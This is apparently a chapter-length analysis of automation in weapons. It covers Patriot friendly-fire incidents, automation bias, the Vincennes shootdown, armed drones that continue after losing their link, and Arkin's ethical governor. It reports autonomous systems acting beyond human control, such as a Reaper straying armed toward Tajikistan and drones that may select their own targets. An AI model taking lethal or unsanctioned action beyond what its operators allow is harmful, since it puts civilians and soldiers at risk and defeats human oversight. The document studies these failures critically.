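After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until somebody made it ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

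On the night of 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when a battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Central Command's findings, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery also detected a missile, and its crew concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports.

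Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, describes that night in *Blue On Blue*, relying on unnamed sources. In his account, the screens showed a highly credible missile symbol, a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the second battery's own position. An operator could have called up the track's speed by pressing a tab, but the Patriot missiles were launched before anybody checked.

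According to Hawley, the officer at the command centre wanted to prepare to fire and had ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher engaged the track at once. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. According to the Washington Post's summary, the centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs's sources support Hawley's version, but none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so neither account can be checked against a recording.

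The agreement between batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft could create false missile tracks. If two radars each mislabel one aircraft in a thousand for unrelated reasons, both will mislabel the same aircraft only once in a million. But if the radars interfere with each other, one fault can produce both reports, and the second report then adds almost no evidence.

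It is also uncertain whether the speed check would have saved White. If the track followed his aircraft, the check should have exposed the error, because a jet is much slower than a ballistic missile. But Hawley believes the track was a phantom, in which case the speed displayed for it could have looked convincing. He thinks the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on White's F/A-18, which happened to be there.

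Riggs reports that another battery, about 160 kilometres further back, received orders to fire at White's wingman, whose aircraft had also begun to appear as a missile on the display. Its officers had more time, and after examining the flight data they held fire. The next day, the display at the battery that had shot down White showed 15 supposed missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did not shoot. Sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft.

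This scepticism could have come sooner, because a Patriot unit in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. But according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody warned the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs had watched a battalion there nearly fire on a Navy F/A-18 before an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, shouted at the soldiers not to shoot.

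### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection and about 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose the software recognises all nine missiles and wrongly labels 0.1 per cent of the friendly flights. This error rate is purely illustrative. Then

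false alarms = 41,000 × 0.001 = 41

share of alarms that are real = 9 / (9 + 41) = 18 per cent

A crew that heard the software was "99.9 per cent accurate" might trust an alarm completely, when four out of five would be false. The result depends heavily on the error rate:

| Friendly flights mislabelled | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 410 | 2 per cent |
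| 0.1 per cent | 41 | 18 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | about 4 | 69 per cent |
| 0.001 per cent | fewer than 1 | 96 per cent |

One aircraft may pass many radars, so errors are better counted per observation than per flight. The board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. With five million observations, for example, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 5,000 false labels. Keeping the number down to 41 would require an error rate of no more than about one in 120,000. The calculation also leaves out phantom tracks, and Riggs reports hundreds of false tracks during the war.

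In the example, 18 per cent is the share of alarms that are genuine. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, gives the same figure for the share of US Patriot engagements that were mistakes. Two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, and the other nine were against missiles. *Machine Failing* counts 12 engagements, apparently because it includes a third friendly-fire incident. A US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

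An independent check that rejects nine out of ten false alarms and confirms every real missile would raise the share of real alarms from 18 to 69 per cent, leaving about four false alarms beside the nine real ones. But a check that repeats the first system's error would not remove any false alarms.

A crew may be right to fire even when most alarms are false. Suppose an alarm has an 18 per cent chance of being real, a missile that gets through would kill 28 people, and a mistaken shot would kill an aircraft's crew of two. Holding fire then leads to 0.18 × 28 ≈ 5 expected deaths, against 0.82 × 2 ≈ 1.6 for firing. If the missile threatened only three people, holding fire would be better, with about 0.5 expected deaths. If the aircraft might be an airliner, the expected deaths from firing would be far higher. The label on the screen doesn't show what a battery is protecting or what else may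 be in the air, so somebody has to consider both beforehand.

### Automation bias

Hawley defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation, and his team found it among the Patriot crews. An operator monitoring the system may miss a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it, or may follow the machine's advice even when other information contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested for both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though they could see correct readings that contradicted it.

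Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied decisions closer to those of a weapon's operator in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*. In two experiments, more than 500 participants saw a rapid series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

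Knowledge of AI may help people judge its advice, but the benefit does not rise steadily with knowledge. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short course could therefore make operators more confident in the machine without making them better at judging it.

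None of these participants belonged to a trained missile crew with seconds to live if the alarm was real. Fear of dying could make people check more carefully or, just as plausibly, fire sooner. The students in the first experiment had correct instruments, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing that could contradict the label. Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation, because even a suspicious crew would have needed a working data link, the Mode 1 codes or more time to check the label.

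The job also makes careful supervision difficult. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert through long periods when nothing happens, and they need time to understand the situation when something does. Hawley concludes that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever the formal rules about human control.

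### USS Vincennes

A human crew had made a worse mistake 15 years earlier. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, helps classify them and matches weapons to targets. Aegis could operate with a high degree of automation, but the crew made the decision to fire, about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

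*Machine Failing* recounts the official finding that Aegis supplied accurate data. The system's readings showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them.

The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to remember or write down one reading and compare it with a later one, during a fight with Iranian speedboats. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships in the Vietnam War, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show the change directly, but Aegis went to sea without it.

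Another possible cause was a change in track numbers. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. An operator who asked for an update under the old number would then have compared the altitudes of two different aircraft. If the airliner was at 7,000 feet and the Navy aircraft at 3,000, the airliner would have seemed to drop 4,000 feet, even though both readings were correct. A third possibility is that somebody mistook the decreasing distance to the airliner for its altitude. The surviving evidence does not show which of these happened.

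Requiring a human decision would therefore not have been enough on the Vincennes, whose crew had four minutes, more time than either Patriot crew had. *Machine Failing* argues that both systems had the same underlying fault: contractors fixed the design early and saw how operators used it only when changes had become expensive. The missing altitude indicator fits this explanation well, as do Patriot's problems with IFF, which were known long before the war. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a former head of Pentagon testing who said that tests had revealed identification problems as far back as the early 1990s. But the design can't be the whole explanation, because two Patriot batteries with the same kind of equipment faced similar false tracks on 2 April, and one held fire.

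### The case for automatic defence

Patriot's deadliest failure in combat came in February 1991, when a battery did not fire at an Iraqi missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran, and the error had become too large for the system to track the missile properly. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they had not treated the problem as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

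In 2003 the batteries engaged all nine threatening missiles, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Defense Science Board counts eight certain successes and one probable success. In *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the U.S. Army claims all nine as successes. By either count, a rule that kept Patriot from firing would probably have led to deaths if it had been in force from the start.

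The argument for automation is stronger when many missiles arrive together. If 12 arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one, the operator can check only six in that time. Hawley, who distrusts Patriot's automatic mode more than most, accepts that defence against such an attack requires a high level of automation and that an operator who intervenes too much can defeat the purpose of the automation.

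Ships' crews face the same difficulty at closer range. Phalanx, a rapid-firing naval gun with its own radar, can by itself search for, track and shoot at an incoming missile. A missile travelling at 280 metres per second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in little more than five seconds. That leaves the crew almost no time to judge each target once Phalanx is on automatic, so their important decision is when to switch it to that mode. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The aircraft's two crew members survived.

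Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience as a US Army platoon leader that people must keep lethal decisions in close ground combat. Ramos is more open to autonomy in the air, arguing that the sky is structured and predictable, which makes it "straightforward" for sensors to tell objects apart. But the Patriot crews in Kuwait and Iraq had to pick out nine missiles among thousands of friendly flights, despite faulty transponders and interference between radars. Ramos's claim may still hold at high altitudes or over empty ocean.

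Allowing automatic fire at ballistic missiles but requiring approval for aircraft protects aircraft only if the software does not mistake them for missiles. The batteries that shot down White were already in a mode meant for ballistic missiles, and the software applied the permission to fire to anything it had labelled as one. A limit that does not rely on the label, such as a corridor in which no battery may fire, would be less vulnerable to this error. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, though an enemy who learned where they were might use them too.

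### Changes after 2003

Hawley writes that the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, first responded to White's death by forbidding the batteries to fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. According to The National Interest's *Fact*, commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF.

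Requiring permission to fire protected pilots but could have left troops undefended, because a ballistic missile might land before permission arrived. Hawley thinks the requirement effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out whether the delay would have left troops undefended. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot.

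Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, so an order to prepare a launcher can no longer become an order to fire, as it could under the standby arrangement of 2003. The Army also gave battalions satellite radios and improved the software that classifies tracks and matches them between radars. The British Tornado inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

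Hawley is less impressed by the changes to training. Instructors added situations like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's labels, but courses did not become much longer. The Army kept moving people to other jobs before they became experts. A trial of training built around difficult cases gave good results, but units then bought some of the equipment and adopted little of the teaching method. In later tests, crews still made similar mistakes when something unexpected happened.

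As far as the public record shows, nobody's career ended over White's death. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to ready status, because there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair because the officer had done what the Army trained its crews to do.

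Friendly fire remains a problem. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier and had just faced drones and cruise missiles from the Houthi movement in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shooting, and a near miss in the same incident, to many problems, some of them systemic.

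## Armed drones that continue after losing their link

A Patriot crew may lack time and information, but it is close to its weapon and can always send it a command. The operator of an armed drone may be on another continent, and a fault, the terrain or enemy jamming can cut the radio link at any time. People therefore have to decide beforehand what the drone will do if it loses the link, and the possible instructions range from flying home to finding something to attack.

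### Six instructions for lost link

| Instruction | Who picks the target | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Nobody | The way home may cross a border, a mountain or friendly troops, with weapons still on board |
| Circle and wait | Nobody | The fuel runs out, or the enemy shoots the drone down before the link comes back |
| Land | Nobody | The enemy captures the drone, or it comes down on people |
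| Abandon the attack and crash in a chosen place | Nobody | The target escapes, and explosives may remain on the ground |
| Continue to a target that a human chose | A human, before the link failed | The target has changed, and nobody can call off the attack |
| Search for a target | The machine | The drone attacks something that no human has looked at |

A large drone with hours of fuel can use any of these. A cheap explosive drone often has too little battery to fly home, and if it did return, it would bring a live warhead to its own operators. Its options are therefore mostly limited to crashing or continuing.

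Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009) describes lost link as a common problem for two large American drones, the Predator and the bigger Reaper. Predator pilots prepare for it by constantly updating a preset flight pattern. The stored pattern is based on an earlier situation, so a straight line home that was safe at noon may run into a mountain two hours later.

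A US Air Force accident report shows how an ordinary mishap, without any enemy jamming, can bring that instruction into play. A Reaper was on its final approach to an airfield when another Reaper, transmitting at high power on the ground, drowned out its signals to the crew. About a minute later the crew cut their own signals to the aircraft, as emergency procedures required, so that it would fall back on its stored "emergency mission".

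### The Reaper that flew towards Tajikistan

On 13 September 2009, a crew lost control of a Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to the US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), drawing on press reports of leaked Pentagon documents, adds that it was armed and heading for Tajikistan.

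Controllers in the United States tried repeatedly to regain control. As a last resort, an Air Force F-15E fighter knocked out the Reaper's engine with a missile. A controller regained the link at the last minute and steered the drone into a remote mountainside. The Air Force had no reports of injured civilians. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* calls this the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant uncrewed aircraft.

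The Reaper's lost-link instructions almost certainly didn't include leaving Afghanistan with weapons on board. The Air Force announced the crash before its investigation and gave no cause, but the incident shows that a harmless default works only if the aircraft can carry it out. The F-15E did the job that a separate flight safety computer does on a rocket. It could do so because the Reaper flew a steady course and a fighter was within reach. An army that launches thousands of small drones can't send a fighter after each one that strays.

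Other lost-link defaults have failed less dramatically. A Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost the link that sent its data to the ground and did not return. According to the US Air Force, searchers found the wreckage the next day, downwind of its last reported position. In June 2015, a fuel leak caught fire on another Predator and damaged both its data link and its flight controls, so it lost contact and the ability to fly its lost-link route at the same time. A third Predator lost its link in September 2017. US Air Force investigators could not determine why, and they never found the aircraft. These cases don't show how often the defaults fail, because accident reports leave out drones that lost their link and flew home.

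### The Harpy

The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars, needs no link. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints a description of the weapon from The Verge. Soldiers launch the Harpy from the ground towards an area, where it can circle for up to nine hours. It searches for signals from air-defence radars and dives onto any radar it finds. It circles because crews often switch their radars off when they fear an attack, so a weapon that flew straight in might find no signal to follow.

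People choose the Harpy's search area and the kind of signal it targets, and fuel limits how long it can fly, but nobody chooses the particular radar or the moment of the attack. It therefore fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, although it predates modern machine learning by decades. IAI has called it autonomous. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer, told The Verge that experts have long disagreed about whether such loitering munitions count as autonomous weapons.

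The Harpy's target profile is unusually good because few civilian sources emit similar signals. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher who wrote about the Libyan case below, points out that a child walking down the street doesn't carry a high-powered radar. But airports use radar too, so the profile has to be narrow enough to exclude them. The signal also carries no information about who is standing beside the antenna. A commander who launches a Harpy at eight in the morning may be authorising an attack at five in the afternoon on a place that nobody has checked since that morning.

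### What the UN panel found about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can steer it, but its manufacturer, STM, says it can also use machine learning to target vehicles and people. If so, its target profile is based on appearance, which is much less distinctive than a radar signal.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, described a 2020 offensive by the UN-backed government against Khalifa Haftar's forces. It reported that remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". News outlets around the world then asked whether a robot had killed people on its own for the first time.

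The panel established that Turkey had supplied Kargu-2s in breach of the embargo, but not that a Kargu-2 chose its own target or attacked while disconnected. It attributed no death to one. The word "or" in its account leaves open whether ordinary drones made all the attacks. Even a Kargu-2 able to work without a link may have had one at the time. The panel gave no technical evidence about the drones' programming, and its annex on the Kargu-2 is an infographic.

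Some press accounts also went beyond the panel's report. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) dates the use to March 2020, but the panel gives no date for the attacks. It says only that the government announced the offensive on 27 March, and lists the Kargu-2 as identified on 27 May. The Verge took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's soldiers, but in the report the phrase follows a sentence about Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to those.

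Turkish officials and STM denied the story. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that autonomous attack was technologically possible but that humans controlled even the flight to the target. Turkish military sources told Gürcan (2021) that the drones had flown to the target area autonomously but that the software had not been allowed to select and hit targets. The two accounts agree that a human controlled the attack but contradict each other about the flight. STM and all of these Turkish sources had an interest in denying the story.

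UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes that it is "impossible to say" whether the drones crossed the threshold for autonomous weapons. Most definitions would cover them if their software distinguished between kinds of target and carried out the whole attack. If the software only tracked an object in the camera picture, the drones were closer to heat-seeking missiles. Outsiders have little chance of settling the question, because both look the same from the ground and a drone that explodes on impact usually destroys its own records.

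STM's later publicity does little to clarify what the Kargu does without an operator. STM (2026) claims that 20 Kargus achieved the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" with live ammunition at a Turkish exercise. Another STM press release calls a version of the Kargu "fully autonomous" but reports that it made its attack "under operator control". A buyer or diplomat would have to ask each time which functions "fully autonomous" covers. Even if the claim about the exercise is accurate, an exercise doesn't test how the drones respond to soldiers who surrender or civilians who enter the area.

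### Guidance and selection in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones a year, and each jams the other's links. Jamming makes thousands of drones crash early, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, a summary of Reuters reporting. Developers responded with software that can finish the flight using camera images.

Guidance and selection, two functions of that software, are easy to confuse. Suppose a drone's camera shows three army trucks and a farm tractor. With guidance, the operator marks the truck on the left, the link fails, and the software keeps the drone pointed at that truck. To do this, it only has to recognise the same truck from one picture to the next. With selection, the operator marks nothing. The software decides which of the four objects are targets and attacks one of them, so it has to distinguish the tractor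 from the army trucks.

Software meant only to guide a drone to a chosen target can accidentally select a different one. If a tractor passes in front of the marked truck, the software may start following the tractor, and the drone then attacks it. A pilot from a Ukrainian unit that tested one version of the software told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did poorly at tracking moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground.

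Independent researchers have found that drones mostly use autonomy to steer towards a target that a person has chosen. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the American think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers and covers events up to the end of 2024. It found that drones could recognise equipment, lock on from about 1 kilometre in combat and steer themselves in, but typically did not find, select and attack targets by themselves, and people decided whether to attack. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the number it built that year. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, similarly found that Ukrainian and Russian drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify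 the target and some communication link to that operator.

The best-known Ukrainian drone attack, Operation Spider's Web, took place in the same month, on 1 June 2025. Ukrainian agents used dozens of drones, reportedly smuggled into Russia on trucks. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that the attack destroyed or damaged as many as 41 aircraft on several bases. Ukraine's security service, which ran the operation, said that some drones lost their signal and continued under AI control along a planned route to designated targets. This claim comes from one side in the war. If it is true, the AI was guiding the drones to targets that people had picked during about 18 months of planning. Bombers parked on a military airfield are also among the easiest targets to identify beforehand, and they stay in place.

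Evidence from 2026 shows wider use and a less clear boundary between human and software target selection. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports the Ukrainian ministry's account of long-range drones that find their position by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, much as OSIRIS-REx compared Bennu with its catalogue of features. For the final approach, the drones switch from manual guidance to autonomous control and identify military equipment in live video. The switch from manual guidance suggests that a person has already picked the target, or at least the place. But software that identifies equipment during the approach has part of the capability it would need to select a target by itself.

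Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) goes further and says that Ukraine's Hornet drones "autonomously hunt" for supply trucks up to 100 miles (about 160 kilometres) behind the front. Taken literally, this means the drones select their own targets, but the phrase alone doesn't establish that. The same newsletter elsewhere describes the technology as terminal guidance that takes over when the operator loses contact, and CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often call any uncrewed system "autonomous".

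A programmer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard gives a more cautious description in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. He lists tracking, assisted navigation, guidance in the last stretch and locking on by camera, and says Ukraine is "not at full independent 'killer robot' level". He probably knows, since he works on these systems, but a single attack by a machine that selected its own target could easily go unnoticed. A News observed in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in an individual attack.

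### The argument from jamming

The main military argument for letting drones continue after losing their link is that an enemy could otherwise protect a tank by jamming the link. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), that his unit "simply could not hit" one target 20 kilometres away without additional guidance.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage a target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It describes this as three to four times more likely, although its own ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The figures come from interviews, and some of the people interviewed make the drones. With rates of 15 and 75 per cent, 15 hits would take

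15 ÷ 0.15 = 100 drones, of which 85 miss

15 ÷ 0.75 = 20 drones, of which 5 miss

Each drone that misses comes down with its explosive somewhere else, possibly on somebody's house. A rule that requires the link until the end of the flight therefore also has victims, and opponents of autonomous weapons should count them. But the success rate does not measure whether the drone hit the right target. Reuters says only that the target 20 kilometres away "appeared to be" a Russian tank.

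The argument also depends on every link being vulnerable to jamming. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect, and the pilot who spoke to Euromaidan Press expected such drones to become more common. A cable limits a drone's range and may snag or break, so it only partly solves the problem of jamming.

Critics of continued attack can reply that jamming is also when the human's picture of the target goes stale. The operator cannot see a bus arrive, and anybody else who sees it cannot warn the drone. How serious this is depends on the delay. Suppose civilians turn up at a given spot at random, once every 50 minutes on average. The chance that some have arrived t minutes after a human last looked is

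P = 1 − e^(−t/50)

| Situation | Time since a human looked | Chance that civilians have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Last kilometre at 20 metres per second | 50 seconds | 2 per cent |
| Flight of 160 kilometres at 100 kilometres per hour | 96 minutes | 85 per cent |
| Harpy at the end of its nine hours | 9 hours | almost 100 per cent |

The rate and speeds are invented. In an empty desert the chance would stay near zero, and in a town it would rise much faster. The drone's camera may also notice some of the arrivals. But the rows differ so much that "continuing after lost link" can hardly be called one practice. Jamming is a strong reason to let a drone continue over the last kilometre, where guidance to an already chosen target solves the problem and little can change. It is a much weaker reason to let the drone select its own targets. A drone that hunts for trucks deep behind the front does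 need to select targets if it has no link, because no operator could have marked a moving truck 96 minutes earlier. This shows that target selection has a military use, but not that the software can tell an army truck from a civilian one.

Another objection to giving a drone more freedom once its link fails is that the enemy would then determine when humans lose control. So would anyone who caused interference by mistake, like the crew of the Reaper on the ground. A drone could instead have the same permissions with or without a link, so that it might finish an attack a human had ordered but never begin another. A US Defense Department rule on lost communications makes a similar distinction for some weapons.

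### When the target changes after the link is lost

Suppose an operator marks a squad of soldiers 1 kilometre away as a target, and jamming then cuts the link. During the remaining 50 seconds of the drone's flight, the soldiers drop their rifles and raise their hands, which makes it illegal to attack them.

If the people under attack surrender after the link is lost, a drone instructed to return, circle, land or abandon the attack leaves them alive. The drawback of these defaults is that they also leave people who have not surrendered, and are still lawful targets, free to go on fighting. A drone that continues will probably kill the people who surrendered, because its software tracks shapes that surrendering barely changes. The duty to call off an unlawful attack doesn't protect them, because nobody who could call it off knows about the surrender.

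In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu considers whether the drone could recognise that a soldier has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. Software might detect a dropped weapon, but a wounded soldier may be unable to let go of a rifle, and a camera may not recognise someone who is unconscious or has internal injuries. Nasu warns that using a system known to be unable to spare such people may amount to an order to give no quarter, which is a crime. The question arose in Libya, where the panel described Haftar's units as retreating in disarray.

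Nasu nevertheless rejects the idea that a human must judge each target at the moment of attack, and asks why a selective drone should be less humane than long-range artillery. The comparison works well for the last 50 seconds, since nobody can recall a shell in flight either. But unlike a shell, a drone can turn away. If designers could make it do so with reasonable reliability when a person raises their hands, it would be hard to argue that the precaution was not feasible.

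If the drone is searching for its own target, the soldiers may have surrendered before it arrives, and no human will have looked at them. Their safety then depends on whether the software can recognise a surrender. The Harpy is an exception, because a radar crew that gives up may well switch off the radar, leaving the Harpy with nothing to attack. It would still dive onto a radar left running.

Suppose the soldiers keep fighting and a bus full of civilians stops beside them. A camera can detect a bus more easily than a surrender, so designers could add a fixed limit that makes the drone veer off when a new vehicle appears near the target. The enemy could exploit this by parking cars next to its soldiers. The Harpy has no similar protection, because a bus beside a radar does not change the radar's signal.

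Nasu's main remedy is to let such drones work unsupervised only where commanders expect no civilians and have taken every feasible precaution to keep it that way. The ICRC also wants a treaty to limit the area and duration of use. Keeping drones to areas without civilians solves the problem of the bus, provided no civilians are actually there, but not the problem of surrender, because soldiers can surrender anywhere. A time limit helps with both, because much less can change in 50 seconds than in nine hours.

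## The proposal to build the laws of war into the weapon

When a drone loses its link, its operators can't tell it whether an attack is still lawful. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed that the weapon check this itself. In 2006 he proposed a project to the US Army Research Office that led to the "ethical governor", a program that checks each use of force beforehand and blocks it if it would break the rules. The program is named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within set bounds. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system.

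### From a proposed attack to a decision

The governor sits between the software that controls the weapon and the weapon itself. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a prototype for a simulated drone. It has four inputs:

- the action that the controller proposes, such as attacking a convoy;
- what the sensors take the target to be, with a certainty λ between 0 and 1;
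- outside intelligence and details of the mission, such as its boundaries;
- the rules, each of which is either a prohibition or an obligation.

A long-term store holds the laws of war, and changing it requires special "two-key" permission. A short-term store holds the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders about when to use force on a particular mission. In symbols, the governor allows an attack only if

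λ ≥ τ, and no F is true, and at least one O is true, and H ≤ L(N)

where τ is a threshold that people set before the mission, the Fs are the prohibitions and the Os the obligations. H is the expected civilian harm, and L(N) is the most harm allowed for a target of military importance N. In words, the target must be certain enough, no rule may forbid the attack, some order must require it, and the harm must be acceptable. If no order requires the attack, the drone holds fire. A monitor built on a barrier function, by contrast, leaves the controller alone until it nears a limit.

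To estimate the harm, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point that would destroy the target. It discards those that break a prohibition and keeps the least harmful of the rest. If the harm is still too high, it tries the next weapon, and when no weapons are left it blocks the attack. The prototype used the following limits, which Arkin and colleagues call purely hypothetical.

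| Importance of target | No civilian harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 and 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

After a refusal, the drone resumes its mission and the governor reports which rule blocked the attack. Each rule also has a setting that makes it active or inactive, so operators can override limits that are fixed for the machine.

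The governor was one of four parts in Arkin's design, according to an abstract reproduced by the research network FoAM. Another part would build the rules into the drone's behaviour from the start, so that it seldom proposed an unlawful attack. A third would adapt after mistakes. A counter that Arkin called guilt would rise when an attack did more harm than predicted, and would eventually disable the more destructive weapons. The fourth, the "responsibility advisor", would tell operators before a mission what they would be responsible for and record their acceptance. The governor would allow no attack until somebody had accepted responsibility.

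### The funeral and the convoy

Arkin and colleagues describe two simulated tests in detail. The drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs, and its targets had an importance of 2. Its controller tried to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor had attacks to stop.

In the first test, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where the drone had permission to attack. One rule prohibited attacking any identified target near a cultural landmark, and the cemetery counted as a landmark. The governor blocked the attack without having to estimate the harm.

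In the second, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a full block of flats to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition applied to the convoy itself, and an order required the drone to attack convoys. The governor began with the bomb, which had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy. It rejected release points that would have damaged the hospital or the flats, then found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The table allows low civilian harm for a target of importance 2, so the governor permitted the attack.

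The order of the search affected the result. In the prototype's invented figures, a Hellfire has only a 20 per cent chance of success, but it endangers civilians within 6 metres, against about 600 metres for the bomb. If each missile is a separate attempt, four of them would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 per cent

and a taxi more than 6 metres away would escape. The governor never compares the two options, because it stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable. Whether to accept a 59 per cent chance instead of 90 per cent for the sake of the people in the taxi is a serious question under the duty to take precautions. Here a programmer had answered it by choosing where the search began.

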